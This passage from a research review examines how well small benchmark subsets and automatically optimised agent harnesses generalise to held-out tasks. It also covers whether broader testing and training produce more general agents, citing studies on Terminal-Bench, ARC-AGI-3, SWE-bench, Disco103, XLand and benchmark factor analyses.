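None of the studies that proposed these subsets tested whether a subset still predicts the full ranking after designers tune their agents to it. Aggarwal and colleagues ran a related experiment, which tested overfitting in how tasks are chosen rather than in how agents are built. They asked a coding agent to invent better ways of picking 32 tasks from OSWorld2 and predicting full scores from them. The coding agent had results from six models, and its only feedback was its average error on those six. Over 34 attempts, that error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. On a seventh, held-out model, the error went from 3.90 to 4.00. With only one held-out model the exact figures mean little, but the search had clearly overfit to the six models instead of finding a better way to choose tasks.

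In reinforcement learning, the simulations by Patterson and colleagues come closest to testing whether tuning on a few tasks gives reliable rankings. When they tuned on only two of their six environments, the rankings were unstable. With four environments and 100 runs per setting, the order of the deep learning algorithms became clear, but they still judged the design too unreliable to recommend. They chose their subsets at random, so the experiment doesn't show whether tuning on a carefully chosen subset like Atari-5 would work better.

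*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) put many benchmarks on a common scale and found no statistically significant difference in how capable models looked on benchmarks for which a leading AI company had publicly reported a score and on the rest. If companies were tuning to the reported benchmarks, or publishing only flattering results, their models should look more capable on those. But the study compared whole benchmarks rather than individual tasks, and companies may also have prepared for the benchmarks they didn't report. The comparison would also miss tuning that raised scores on both groups equally.

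A proper experiment would be straightforward on Atari. Several groups would tune their algorithms on only the Atari-5 games, then run them on all 57. They would compare how accurately the Atari-5 scores predict the full results for these algorithms and for algorithms tuned on other games.

Until someone does this, designers can reasonably develop on a separate set of games and use Atari-5 only at the end. Aitchison and colleagues provide a set for tuning, made up of Assault, Ms. Pacman and Yar's Revenge, which predicts the median with an error of about 17%. These precautions help keep a single paper from overfitting to Atari-5, but the field can still overfit by copying whichever methods have the best Atari-5 scores.

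The other precaution is to draw the subset at random after the designs are final and run every agent on the same draw. Designers could then tune only to the full suite, which is more expensive, and the subset would still be a fair sample of it. Ndzomga's results suggest that this would barely reduce accuracy on *Terminal-Bench*. It would be riskier on CORE-Bench Hard, where random subsets of about 14 of the 45 tasks had an average rank correlation of 0.78 with the full set, and the worst subset had 0.59.

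## Do agent designs tuned on one set of tasks work on others?

In 2026, several teams tuned a harness on some tasks and tested it on others. They could repeat this many times because a language model did the tuning. No one has yet run a similar experiment for Atari-5.

### Harness optimisation as a loop

Harness optimisation, or harness evolution, means improving a harness while the model stays the same. Engineers do it by reading the records of failed runs and changing the prompts or tools. In the automatic version, a coding agent does this work in a loop:

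1. Run the agent on a set of development tasks.
2. Collect the scores and the records of what went wrong.
3. Have a model write one or more edited versions of the harness.
4. Run the new versions on the same tasks and keep whichever harness scores best.
5. Start again from that harness.

Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, write the choice of the next harness as

$$H_{t+1} = \underset{H \in \mathcal{C}_t \cup \{H_t\}}{\arg\max}\ \hat S(H),$$

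where $H_t$ is the current harness, $\mathcal{C}_t$ is the set of new versions and $\hat S$ is the average score on the development tasks.

This loop can overfit in two ways. Keeping the best of many versions favours lucky ones, as with the twenty harness variants. The coding agent also reads why particular tasks failed, so it can write fixes for those tasks into the harness. A harness is a program, so it has room for any number of these special cases, whereas a learning rate is a single number and can store very little information about any one game.

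Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, measure the overstatement with what they call the harness adaptation gap. It is the gain on the development tasks minus the gain on held-out tasks:

$$G_t = \bigl[J_{\text{dev}}(H_t) - J_{\text{dev}}(H_0)\bigr] - \bigl[J_{\text{test}}(H_t) - J_{\text{test}}(H_0)\bigr],$$

where $J$ is the average score on each set of tasks and $H_0$ is the starting harness. Subtracting the starting scores allows for one set being harder than the other. The gap alone doesn't show whether a harness is worth using. A harness that gains 15 points on development tasks and 6 on held-out tasks has a gap of 9, and so does one that gains 5 and loses 4.

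### No gain on 34 unseen terminal tasks

Earlier studies of the loop often used a benchmark's own tests as feedback during the search, then reported the score on the same tasks. Wang and colleagues instead split *Terminal-Bench 2.1* into 45 tasks for the search, 10 for choosing among the resulting harnesses and 34 for the final test. They searched with AHE (Agentic Harness Engineering), an existing automatic method, starting from a harness whose only tool was a command shell.

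The average success rate on the 34 test tasks was 63.2% both before and after the search. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed the same and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4.

Each model attempted the 34 tasks twice, so these changes amount to about one success more or less in 68 attempts. Even if every task had a success rate of either 90% or 10%, the average change across the three models would have a standard error of about three points. A large gain is therefore unlikely, but the test was small enough that it could have missed a real gain of four or five points. Ten validation tasks are also too few for choosing a harness reliably, since each task is worth ten points.

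Wang and colleagues also compared the loop with trying several times. Each method had up to five attempts at each of the 89 tasks. In one version the agent had to judge its own attempts, and in the other it could use the benchmark's tests. The table gives averages over the three models. In the version with tests, each method's figure is the share of tasks it solved at least once in five attempts.

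| Method | Without tests | With tests |
|---|---|---|
| Starting harness, one attempt | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five attempts, each building on the last | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| One harness evolved for all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| A harness revised separately for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

With tests, the evolved harness solved 69.7% of tasks on a single attempt, about two points more than the starting harness. Most of the rise to 79.0% came from having five attempts.

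The evolved harness didn't help on the 34 test tasks. If it had, supporters of harness evolution could reasonably object that the comparison is unfair because it ignores later savings: a user runs the search only once but has to run repeated attempts on every new job. Wang and colleagues suggest that the harness may make little difference on *Terminal-Bench* because a shell and a short prompt are enough for most tasks that current models can solve. They also mention that companies may already have trained their models for the benchmark.

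### Adapting to one game at a time

The same team found large gains on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. They compared two agents that both started with VISTA, a strong harness for these games, with its ability to revise its own memory switched off. One agent kept that harness for the whole game, while the other could rewrite its notes, tools and skills as it played. Both had 2,000 actions per game.

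Letting the agent revise its harness raised Claude Opus 4.8's average score over the 25 public games from 43.3 to 77.5. Its score rose on 19 games and fell on four. GPT-5.6 Terra's average rose from 21.1 to 38.2, and its score on one game rose from 11.8 to 100. The agents wrote their own tools, including one that compares successive screens. Revising only the memory produced about half of the gain with Opus and less than a third with Terra.

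This success differs from the kind Wang and colleagues had looked for on *Terminal-Bench*. The agent adapted its harness to a game and was scored on that same game, so there were no held-out tasks and no adaptation gap to measure. A tool that tracks the objects in one game may be useless in the next. The procedure for revising the harness carried over from game to game, but the harnesses it produced did not.

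The results are still legitimate, because ARC-AGI-3 is supposed to measure how quickly an agent learns an unfamiliar game. They are evidence that an agent can learn on the job when the environment gives frequent feedback, but not that a company can tune a harness on some jobs, ship it, and expect it to be better at others.

### Twenty-seven harnesses that models built themselves

Lehmann and Vahdati tested that second possibility on the same 25 games. They had a model build its own harness from a minimal code repository, working in OpenCode, a general-purpose coding harness. The model then revised its harness twice, each time after receiving the scores and records from five development games. They ran all three versions on the other 20 games, which had not been used in development. They repeated this process 27 times, three times for each of nine combinations of model and reasoning effort.

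The two revisions raised the average score by 8.42 points on the development games but by only 2.80 on the held-out games. The 95% interval for the held-out gain was -1.44 to 7.35, so the true average gain could be zero or quite useful. The adaptation gap, which is the difference between the two gains, was 5.62 points, with an interval of 1.78 to 9.77. Before the revisions, the two groups of games had similar average scores, 26.1 and 24.5.

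The revisions suited the five development games better than the other 20. Luck in choosing among versions can't explain this gap, because every lineage ended with its second revision regardless of its score. The models may have written fixes specific to those five games, or any sensible improvement may have helped more on those five. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations because all 27 lineages used the same five games. Leaving out one development game at a time gave gaps of about 3.0 to 7.8 points.

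Results for individual lineages varied widely around the average. Held-out scores rose in 15 lineages and fell in 12. In one lineage, GPT-5.6 Sol repaired the harness's memory and its limit on decisions, and the held-out score rose from 29.2 to 53.6. In another, the revisions replaced a continuing exchange with separate calls and short notes. The cost per game fell from $31 to $7, and the score fell from 44.0 to 22.0.

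The models could have kept the old harness, but each of the 54 revisions added or removed at least 84 lines of code. Lehmann and Vahdati then went back to the finished results and selected, for each lineage, whichever of the three versions had scored best on the development games. This kept the original harness in nine lineages and reduced the number that ended up worse from 12 to five. The average held-out gain rose to 4.53 points, with an interval of 0.81 to 8.68.

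Lehmann and Vahdati devised the rule after seeing the held-out results, so it needs a new test. Its advantage over always using the last version is also less certain than its gain over the original. But the rule makes sense even though development scores are inflated, since inflated scores can still rank three versions of one harness roughly correctly.

The study is also limited to one benchmark, one division of the games and two revisions. Most versions played each game only once, and when Lehmann and Vahdati evaluated one harness ten times, its average score had a standard deviation of about four points. With 27 lineages, they could reliably detect only average changes of about 6.5 points or more. The experiment cost at least $18,129, and evaluating every version ten times would have cost about $145,000. The games are public, so they may have been in some models' training data. The model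 that built each harness also played the games through it, which makes it hard to tell a bad harness from a weak player.

### Gains that carried over

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessCompass*, report the clearest gain on unseen tasks. Starting from a bare shell, they tuned a harness for GPT-5.4 on 50 randomly chosen tasks from *SWE-bench Verified* and tested it on the other 450. The success rate rose from 54.0% to 66.0% on the 50 tasks, and from 51.6% to 60.4% on the 450. AHE, from the same starting point, reached 63.0% on the 50 and 54.7% on the 450.

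The main safeguard was a ban on task-specific edits. An edit could not name a task, a test or a file in the project under repair, or depend on words that appear only in certain tasks. It had to state a general principle and when to apply it. For example, if one shared function passes a wrong value to several others, the agent should repair the shared function. The method also edited the harness's code and its written guidance separately, merged the useful parts of both, and kept each round's result only if the score rose.

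With the ban alone, the harness scored 62.0% on the 50 development tasks and 58.4% on the 450 held-out tasks. Zhang and colleagues then asked the agent where the harness had hindered it on the development tasks. This extra feedback raised the development score to 66.0% but lowered the held-out score to 55.8%. Merging the separate edits raised the held-out score to 60.4%.

The 450 tasks closely resemble the 50, however, because all of them come from the same 12 Python projects, and one project, Django, supplied 231 of the 500. The bare starting harness also left a lot of room for improvement. *HarnessOpt-Bench* shows how much the starting harness can matter. Its optimisers got detailed results on development tasks, only an average score on validation tasks, and no access to the test tasks. The benchmark reports each gain as a share of the distance between the starting score and a perfect one.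 On *Terminal-Bench*, optimisers closed 31% of that distance from a harness that did nothing, 13% from a simple shell loop and 2% from an established coding harness. On GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, the gain also fell to 2% when optimisers began with the strongest of three starting points. A company with a mature harness should therefore expect a much smaller gain than Zhang and colleagues found.

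A harness tuned for one model may not suit another either. Zhang and colleagues' harness raised GPT-5.4's score on the 450 tasks by 8.8 points, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's by only 3.4 points, from 70.2% to 73.6%. On three of the four benchmarks in *HarnessOpt-Bench*, every optimised harness kept only part of its gain with models it had not been tuned for.

### Restraining the search

Xia and colleagues tested for transfer to entirely different benchmarks. Their method, RRSI (Regularized Recursive Self-Improvement), leaves every part of the harness open to change but restrains the search:

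- Each new version may contain only a limited number of separate edits, and the limit falls as the search goes on.
- A critic, which is another copy of the model, reads each edit before any test run and rejects those that contain task names, answers or other details of the benchmark.
- Repeated runs of the unchanged harness show how much its score varies by chance, and a new version may not fall further than that below the best score so far.
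- If a version scores clearly higher, its extra cost must be in proportion. The relative rise in text processed, $\Delta C$, may not exceed $\beta_0 + \beta_1 \Delta S$, where $\Delta S$ is the gain in score and the two constants are fixed in advance.
- Parts of the harness that have brought no gain for several rounds go on a list for deletion.

In one experiment, Xia and colleagues tuned a harness for Claude Opus 4.8 on 120 legal tasks. They gave four other automatic methods the same starting harness and number of candidates. The last column of the table shows the average over three other benchmarks of office and professional work.

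| Harness | 120 tuning tasks | 40 held-out legal tasks | Three other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 |
| Meta-Harness | 93.0 | 89.2 | 40.6 |
| HarnessX | 91.8 | 89.1 | 39.7 |
| TTHE | 91.1 | 88.5 | 38.0 |
| AHE | 90.7 | 88.7 | 39.2 |
| RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 |

RRSI ranked last of the five methods on the tuning tasks but first across the other three benchmarks. All five scored about the same on the 40 held-out legal tasks. Without any of the restraints, RRSI's search reached 92.8 on the tuning tasks and 40.3 on the other benchmarks, and its harness used 57% more text per attempt.

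The evidence from coding is weaker. RRSI tuned its harness on *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, raising Opus 4.8's score there from 74.2% to 80.2%. The same harness raised the score on *SWE-bench Verified* from 82.0% to 83.8%, or nine more tasks out of 500. Single runs on that benchmark can differ by more than two points by chance. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, the gain was 14.1 points on *Terminal-Bench* but 2.2 on *SWE-bench Verified*. Still, the held-out score rose on all six sets of tasks that Xia and colleagues tried, including engineering problems graded by a simulator. They ran the rival methods themselves, so an outside comparison would be useful.

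### Habits that held-out tasks share

Held-out tasks from the same benchmark can miss some overfitting because they share its conventions. *Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from OfficeQA, a set of questions about US Treasury bulletins. In these bulletins, 95.2% of unit statements, such as "in millions", come immediately before a table. An instruction in the harness to look there for units would also help on held-out questions, because they use the same bulletins, but it could fail on documents with another layout.

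The CHASE method uses two models with opposing goals. One edits the harness, and the other looks for a change in the benchmark's format that removes the harness's gain while leaving every question and answer the same. Automatic checks reject changes that alter the task itself. If the loss also appears on fresh tasks, the new format is added to a list, and later versions of the harness must keep their gains under every format on that list.

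Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 of the 51 hard tasks from the repaired *SWE-Bench Pro*, changing the formatting of the problem reports and the order of the fields in the tools' output. With the new format, the gain over the starting harness fell from 8.57 points to 3.81 for HarnessEvolve, an earlier method, and from 11.43 to 10.48 for the final CHASE harness. These figures match five attempts at each task, in which case HarnessEvolve's lead fell from nine extra successes in 105 attempts to four, and CHASE's from 12 to 11. The counts are small, but the idea is attractive because changing a format takes much less work than writing new tasks.

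### More reliable or more able?

An agent can score higher on held-out tasks because it solves tasks it couldn't solve before or because it becomes more reliable on tasks it could already solve. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by running agents up to 128 times on each task. It measured both the average success rate of a single attempt and the share of tasks solved at least once.

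One of their tests has 100 legal cases in which a model must name the criminal charges. Optimising the harness of a small open-weight model, GPT-OSS-20B, raised its single-attempt success rate by 25 percentage points. Most of this gain came from more reliably solving cases the original harness could already solve in some attempts. Over 64 attempts, the original harness solved 53 cases at least once, and the optimised one solved 56, including 49 of the same cases. The small model with the optimised harness beat the much larger GPT-OSS-120B with the original harness by 16 points on a single attempt, but solved four fewer cases over 64 attempts.

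Greater reliability is useful to people who want the job done the first time, but a claim of greater reliability is weaker than one of greater generality, especially for hard tasks. Kim and colleagues repeated the search with more of HotpotQA's hard questions, which need facts from several documents, among the development tasks. On the hard questions, success on one attempt rose from 56.9% to 59.3%, but the share solved at least once in 128 attempts stayed at 73.2%. A larger model with the original harness solved 78.0% of them.

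They also moved the harness that had been tuned on the legal cases and two other datasets to three new ones. After 64 attempts, it had solved 6, 8 and 11 percentage points fewer examples than the starting harness. One reason was a rule in its code that chose the prompt based on the number of possible labels and their average length. If there were at least 30 short labels, the harness used a prompt that allowed several answers separated by semicolons. This suits criminal cases, which can involve several charges. One of the new datasets, Banking77, has many short labels but only one correct label per question, so the harness sometimes gave two answers and got the question wrong. These datasets involve sorting text rather than acting over many steps, but an agent's harness could easily contain a similar rule.

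### When the validation tasks mislead

Choosing a design by its score on unseen tasks does not fully protect against overfitting either, as a case from before the rise of language-model agents shows. ALFRED is a benchmark in which a simulated household robot follows written instructions, such as putting a chilled pan on the counter. It has validation tasks in rooms the robot never saw in training, and test tasks in other unseen rooms. In *On the Limits of Evaluating Embodied Agent Model Generalization Using Validation Sets*, Kim, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) used the validation rooms to choose their design, including the number of layers and length of training.

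The researchers' design had the highest success rate of the comparable methods in the validation rooms, at 13.8% against 12.55% for the best rival. In the test rooms, its success rate fell to 8.57% while the rival's rose to 15.43%, so the test rooms were not simply harder. The researchers suspect that they had overfitted their design choices to the appearance of the validation rooms. The 1.25-point lead in validation was also smaller than the roughly three points by which the same design varied between training runs, so the design may never have been better than the rival.

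They published the result because they believe such reversals are common but rarely reported. They argue that a team that does badly on the test set usually keeps changing its design until it does well, then publishes only the final version. ALFRED limited each account to one test submission a week, which makes this harder. If they are right, published studies overstate how well designs transfer.

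### How large the gap is and what changes it

The table compares gains, in points, on the tasks used for tuning and on other tasks, for studies that report both. The gains on legal tasks are small partly because the starting harness already scored nearly 90.

| Study and method | Tuning tasks | Held-out tasks | Gain on tuning tasks | Gain on held-out tasks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lehmann and Vahdati, two revisions | 5 games | 20 games | 8.4 | 2.8 | 5.6 |
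| Zhang and colleagues, AHE | 50 repair tasks | 450 repair tasks | 9.0 | 3.1 | 5.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues, HarnessCompass | 50 repair tasks | 450 repair tasks | 12.0 | 8.8 | 3.2 |
| Xia and colleagues, no restraints | 120 legal tasks | 40 legal tasks | 3.4 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Xia and colleagues, no restraints | 120 legal tasks | 3 other benchmarks | 3.4 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Xia and colleagues, RRSI | 120 legal tasks | 3 other benchmarks | 1.1 | 3.9 | -2.8 |

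For the two-revision harnesses and AHE, about a third of the gain carried over to other tasks from the same benchmark. With HarnessCompass's safeguards, nearly three-quarters of the gain carried over. Xia and colleagues' unrestrained search kept well over half of its gain on other tasks from the same benchmark, but less than a fifth on other benchmarks. RRSI's negative gap means its harness improved more on other tasks than on its tuning tasks, which it would be unwise to expect in general.

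Several of these studies tested AHE, with quite different results. Wang and colleagues found no gain from it on unseen terminal tasks, although they had switched off the part that looks for existing harnesses elsewhere. Xia and colleagues found a gain of 1.8 points on held-out legal tasks and a loss of half a point on other benchmarks. AHE did better in *SEAGym*, where Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026) tuned on 80 terminal tasks and questions in mathematics and physics, then tested on new tasks from the same sources and on questions from computer science and engineering. It was the only one of three methods to improve on the validation tasks and both sets of test tasks. One study of one optimiser is therefore weak evidence about harness optimisation as a whole.

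More varied development tasks should reduce the gap, because a special case for one kind of task adds less to the overall score when there are many kinds. There is still little direct evidence for this, though Zheng and colleagues report that the variety of source tasks affected how reliable AHE's harnesses were. There is better evidence that variety helps with the reverse problem, fitting a model too closely to a harness. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained in 18 varied harnesses did better in unfamiliar harnesses than models trained in a single one.

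A separate validation set is useful if it is large enough to tell good versions from lucky ones and different enough from the development tasks to expose shortcuts. Wang and colleagues' ten tasks were probably too few. The ALFRED rooms were all unseen, but apparently still too specific.

The easiest safeguard is to keep the starting harness, which a team already has and has usually scored. Zheng and colleagues found that a useful harness could perform much worse after later updates, so a team should save every version. Lehmann and Vahdati report a run in which the agent completed 39 of 40 planned updates while its success on the test tasks fell by 14.5 points.

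## Does broader testing lead to more general agents?

Harnesses tuned on a few tasks usually help less on other tasks, so scores on those few overstate how general the agents are. Whether testing on more kinds of environment causes researchers to build more general agents is a separate question. A broad benchmark could measure generality accurately without affecting what anyone builds, and researchers competing on a narrow benchmark that measures it badly could still find methods that later work almost everywhere.

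Supporters of a narrow shared target argue that it concentrates effort. Many groups work on the same few tasks, quickly see which methods succeed and copy them, and some of those methods then spread to other problems. Supporters of a broad target reply that a trick for one environment barely changes an average score over fifty environments, so researchers keep only methods that work in many of them.

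### When each claim would hold

A simple model shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose a change to an agent's design raises its score on task $i$ by $g + s_i$ points. The general effect $g$ is the same on every task, and the specific effect $s_i$ varies independently from task to task. Among the changes a team might try, both effects average zero, with standard deviations $\sigma_g$ and $\sigma_s$. If the team picks the change with the largest average gain on $n$ tasks, the share of that gain it can expect on new tasks is

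$$\frac{\sigma_g^2}{\sigma_g^2 + \sigma_s^2/n}.$$

With $\sigma_g = 2$ and $\sigma_s = 10$, the share is 17% for five tasks and 67% for fifty. If the team tries twenty changes on fifty tasks, the best one adds about 3.0 points on new tasks. With the same number of runs, a team with five tasks could try 200 changes, but the best one would add only 2.2 points.

If $\sigma_s$ is also 2, the team with five tasks comes out ahead, by 5.0 points to 3.7, because it can try more ideas and more of each gain is general. The model leaves out luck in single runs and copying between teams, but it suggests that narrow targets work well when most improvements are general, and broad ones when most are specific.

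### A learning rule discovered by machine

The evidence closest to a test comes from a project in which a machine designed the learning algorithm. People normally write algorithms such as DQN by hand. In *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) replaced the handwritten rule with a neural network, called the meta-network, that takes in an agent's predictions and rewards and determines how the agent should change. They ran a large population of agents, each in its own environment and all learning by the same rule. They then estimated how a small change in the rule would have affected the agents' performance, adjusted the rule, and repeated this many times. Anyone can use the finished rule to train a new agent in another environment.

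The rule is fitted to the environments used to discover it, much as a research field fits its methods to a benchmark, and the researchers could change those environments and start again. They first discovered a rule, Disco57, on the 57 Atari games and tested it on Procgen's generated games and on DMLab-30, a set of 3D tasks. They then added both suites to the discovery set and produced a second rule, Disco103. Finally, they tested both on three games they had not used to discover either rule: Crafter, NetHack and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

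Oh and colleagues report that the rule became stronger as they increased the number, diversity and complexity of the environments, which supporters of broad targets would predict. But Disco57, a rule fitted only to Atari games, already worked in environments with radically different screens and controls.

The effect of variety is hard to separate from that of experience, since the rule also improved with more total experience. Gaspard (2026) notes in *GREMLIN* that Disco57 reached its best form after about 600 million steps on each game, or 34 billion in all. At the same number of steps per game, 103 games would take about 62 billion. The added suites were also harder than Atari, so a stronger rule might result more from difficulty than from variety.

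Gaspard applied the same method on a small scale to 16 games made from random neural networks. Each game's state is a list of 32 numbers, and a network computes the next state from the current one and the agent's choice of four actions. Half of the reward depends on whether the agent's action matches the one a second random network selects, and half on a random score for the resulting state. After 225 million steps of discovery, the rule did better than its untrained version on all 26 games tested, including six made by people.

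The size of the improvement depended on the kind of game. On four unseen games from the same generator, the rule closed 96% of the gap between random play and DQN. On the six human-made games, it closed between 19% and 65% of the gap between the untrained rule and DQN. Training on sixteen games from one generator apparently helped the rule more on that generator's games than on others, although more training might have narrowed the difference.

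Disco103 did better than this rule on five of the six human-made games, but it had learned from far more experience as well as more varied games. It beat DQN on only two of the six, Q*bert and Seaquest. Gaspard used small agents that read a game's state or the console's memory instead of the screen, and trained them for four million steps, so the comparison is weak evidence about the large agents for which Oh and colleagues developed Disco103. Still, the results suggest that a rule discovered on many environments can be specific to one kind of agent.

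### Training across generated games

An earlier DeepMind project varied the games themselves on a much larger scale. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) introduced XLand, a simulated 3D world in which a program generates both the landscape and the rules. A player's goal combines simple relations, such as being near a purple sphere or seeing an opponent. In hide and seek, for example, one player earns a reward whenever it sees the other, and the other earns one whenever it is not seen.

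One agent trained on 700,000 games, none of them Capture the Flag, and could then play Capture the Flag. It earned some reward on every held-out level that people could solve, though that is much easier than playing well. Training it for 100 million more steps on a new game, which took about 30 minutes of computing, could raise its score drastically, while agents trained from scratch often failed completely.

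Even with many games, ordinary reinforcement learning on a fixed mix of tasks did not produce a capable agent, so Stooke and colleagues had to keep changing the mix as the agents improved. All the games also shared the same physics, controls and building blocks, so the agent's skill was general within XLand but perhaps not beyond it.

### One robot model or four

Robotics researchers have compared narrow and broad training directly. Many current robots run on models that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Developers usually train and adjust these models separately for each benchmark. In *StarVLA-α*, Ye, Gao and colleagues (2026) built a deliberately simple model and trained it both separately on each of four simulated benchmarks and on all four together.

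| Benchmark | Separate models | One joint model |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO (average of four parts) | 97.9% | 97.8% |
| SimplerEnv, WidowX robot | 64.6% | 65.2% |
| SimplerEnv, Google robot, first test | 70.2% | 69.8% |
| SimplerEnv, Google robot, second test | 76.0% | 74.3% |
| RoboTwin 2.0, randomised scenes | 88.3% | 87.8% |
| RoboCasa-GR1 | 53.8% | 57.3% |

(The published LIBERO average for the separate models is 98.8%, but its four parts average 97.9%.)

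Training one model on everything caused almost no loss in performance and added 3.5 points on RoboCasa-GR1, a set of humanoid-robot tasks. The joint model also beat π0.5, a leading rival, by 20% on RoboChallenge, which uses real robots, but the two models differ in more than the variety of their training. Each separate model was tested only on its own benchmark, so the results show that one model can handle four benchmarks, but not that it would do better than the separate models on a fifth. The joint model also trained on more data than they did.

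Another experiment in the same paper shows more directly how testing can affect design. Ye and colleagues compared several versions of the component that turns the model's output into movements. The version modelled on π0, an earlier robot model, did best on all three SimplerEnv tests, beating the simplest version by 0.6 to 2.6 points. On RoboCasa-GR1, however, it scored 48.9% and the simplest version scored 53.8%. A team that tested only on SimplerEnv would probably have chosen the more complicated component, but the results on all four benchmarks gave good reason to keep the simple one. Nobody knows which component would do best on a fifth benchmark.

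### The argument from a general factor

Some people think broad testing matters less for language models because models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.68 for pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, and 0.79 for pairs from the same category.

Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding a few hidden quantities that would account for many correlated scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied it to 156 models and 10 benchmarks, and one factor accounted for 75% of the variance. If that factor is a real general ability, a few benchmarks are enough to measure it, and competing on only a few would do no harm because anything that raised one score would raise the rest. This corresponds to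 a small $\sigma_s$ in the simple model.

The Epoch Capabilities Index takes the idea furthest. It merges 41 benchmarks into one scale with item response theory, the exam statistics that also underlie the choice of middling tasks for smaller test sets. The expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}},$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ its slope, which sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI gives the example of ARC-AGI and WeirdML, which have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.21 and 0.08. Between capabilities of 140 and 150, the expected score rises from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI and from 39% to 59% on WeirdML.

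A statistical procedure estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once, from whatever scores exist. Two models can therefore get comparable numbers without being run on the same tests, as long as other models' scores link those tests. Each model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets them by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

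The formula assumes a single ability, so a good fit doesn't prove that only one exists. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the method, acknowledges that one number can't capture a model's capabilities and uses one for simplicity. Some of the method's errors follow a pattern, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 scoring higher than predicted on *SWE-bench Verified* and several Claude models scoring lower than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for software engineering and mathematics.

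### What the main factor leaves over

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the remainder. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that account for the most variation. The first component gave every benchmark a similar positive weight and accounted for about half of the variation, well below the 75% in the study of 156 models. The two figures come from different methods and benchmarks, and Epoch AI had to fill in many missing scores.

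The second component was only borderline significant. Models with high values tended to do well on agent tasks such as operating a computer, and poorly on video, visual reasoning and very hard mathematics. The five models with the highest values were all Claude models, and GPT-5 had the lowest, hence the name.

The post describes a "deep" world, in which one underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, and a "contingent" world, in which the abilities are separate but companies improve each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. Epoch AI treats the second component as weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

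Two unrelated abilities can look like one when every company improves both each year. If this shared upward trend spreads scores by 20 points and everything else spreads them by 10, scores on the two abilities have a correlation of $20^2/(20^2+10^2)$, or 0.8, even though the correlation is zero among models released in the same month.

Two studies found that a strong common factor remained after adjusting for the shared trend over time, so the trend does not explain all of it. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 96 model configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks. The first of three factors accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks shared, and about half of the variation in that factor was associated with release date. Adjusting for date reduced its share to 59.6%, but the drop was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33. *The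 Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) used 19 models and five benchmarks, and removing a linear trend over time reduced the main factor from 90% of the variance to 77%.

Zhu also found that the average of a model's scores on the other eleven benchmarks predicted 77% of the variation on four benchmarks meant to resemble paid work. Using three factors instead of the average raised this to 81%, but the average predicted better with a different kind of statistical model. A few benchmarks may therefore be enough for a rough ranking of models from different years, but a company choosing between two models released in the same month has more reason to look at separate scores.

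The factor may also be weakening. Krakauer found that it accounted for 92% of the variance on four benchmarks among models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among those released after September 2024, when models that reason at length began to appear. However, the second group contained only four models, and the share stayed above 90% when Krakauer pooled all models up to each date. The evidence of a fall is too weak to rely on, but it is a reason to keep checking.

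### Abilities that no benchmark tests

A factor analysis can only describe the benchmarks in it. Zhu left out MMMU-Pro, the only candidate that tests images, because too few models had scores on it. The factor therefore carries no information about vision, one of the areas where Epoch AI's second component separates the models. Zhu advises that a test of an ability missing from the existing collection needs some outside criterion.

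An ability that every model lacks is even harder to detect. If all models score zero on a benchmark, their scores can't correlate with anything, so the benchmark has no influence on the general factor. Claude Opus 4.6 was among the leading models on most tests in March 2026 but scored almost nothing on ARC-AGI-3's secret games, which untrained people could finish. A general factor computed that month from existing benchmarks would have correctly ranked it near the top but would not have predicted this failure.

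AI companies know the popular tests and train their models on the skills those tests cover, so the scores rise together whether or not the skills are related. Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual benchmark that has not leaked into training data and checking whether its scores follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't tell which benchmarks are unusual for them. Epoch AI also suspects that people pay more attention to benchmarks on which the best models do badly, which would bias any informal collection of unusual benchmarks.

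### Why history cannot settle it

Agents today handle far more kinds of work than the Atari agents of the 2010s did, and benchmarks have become broader over the same period. The broader benchmarks may not be the cause, because computing power, training data and spending also grew, and any of them could have produced the same change. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier study in which the factor that explained the most variance had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of a model's size. Companies rarely publish the size of recent models, and release date is a proxy for everything that improved over time.

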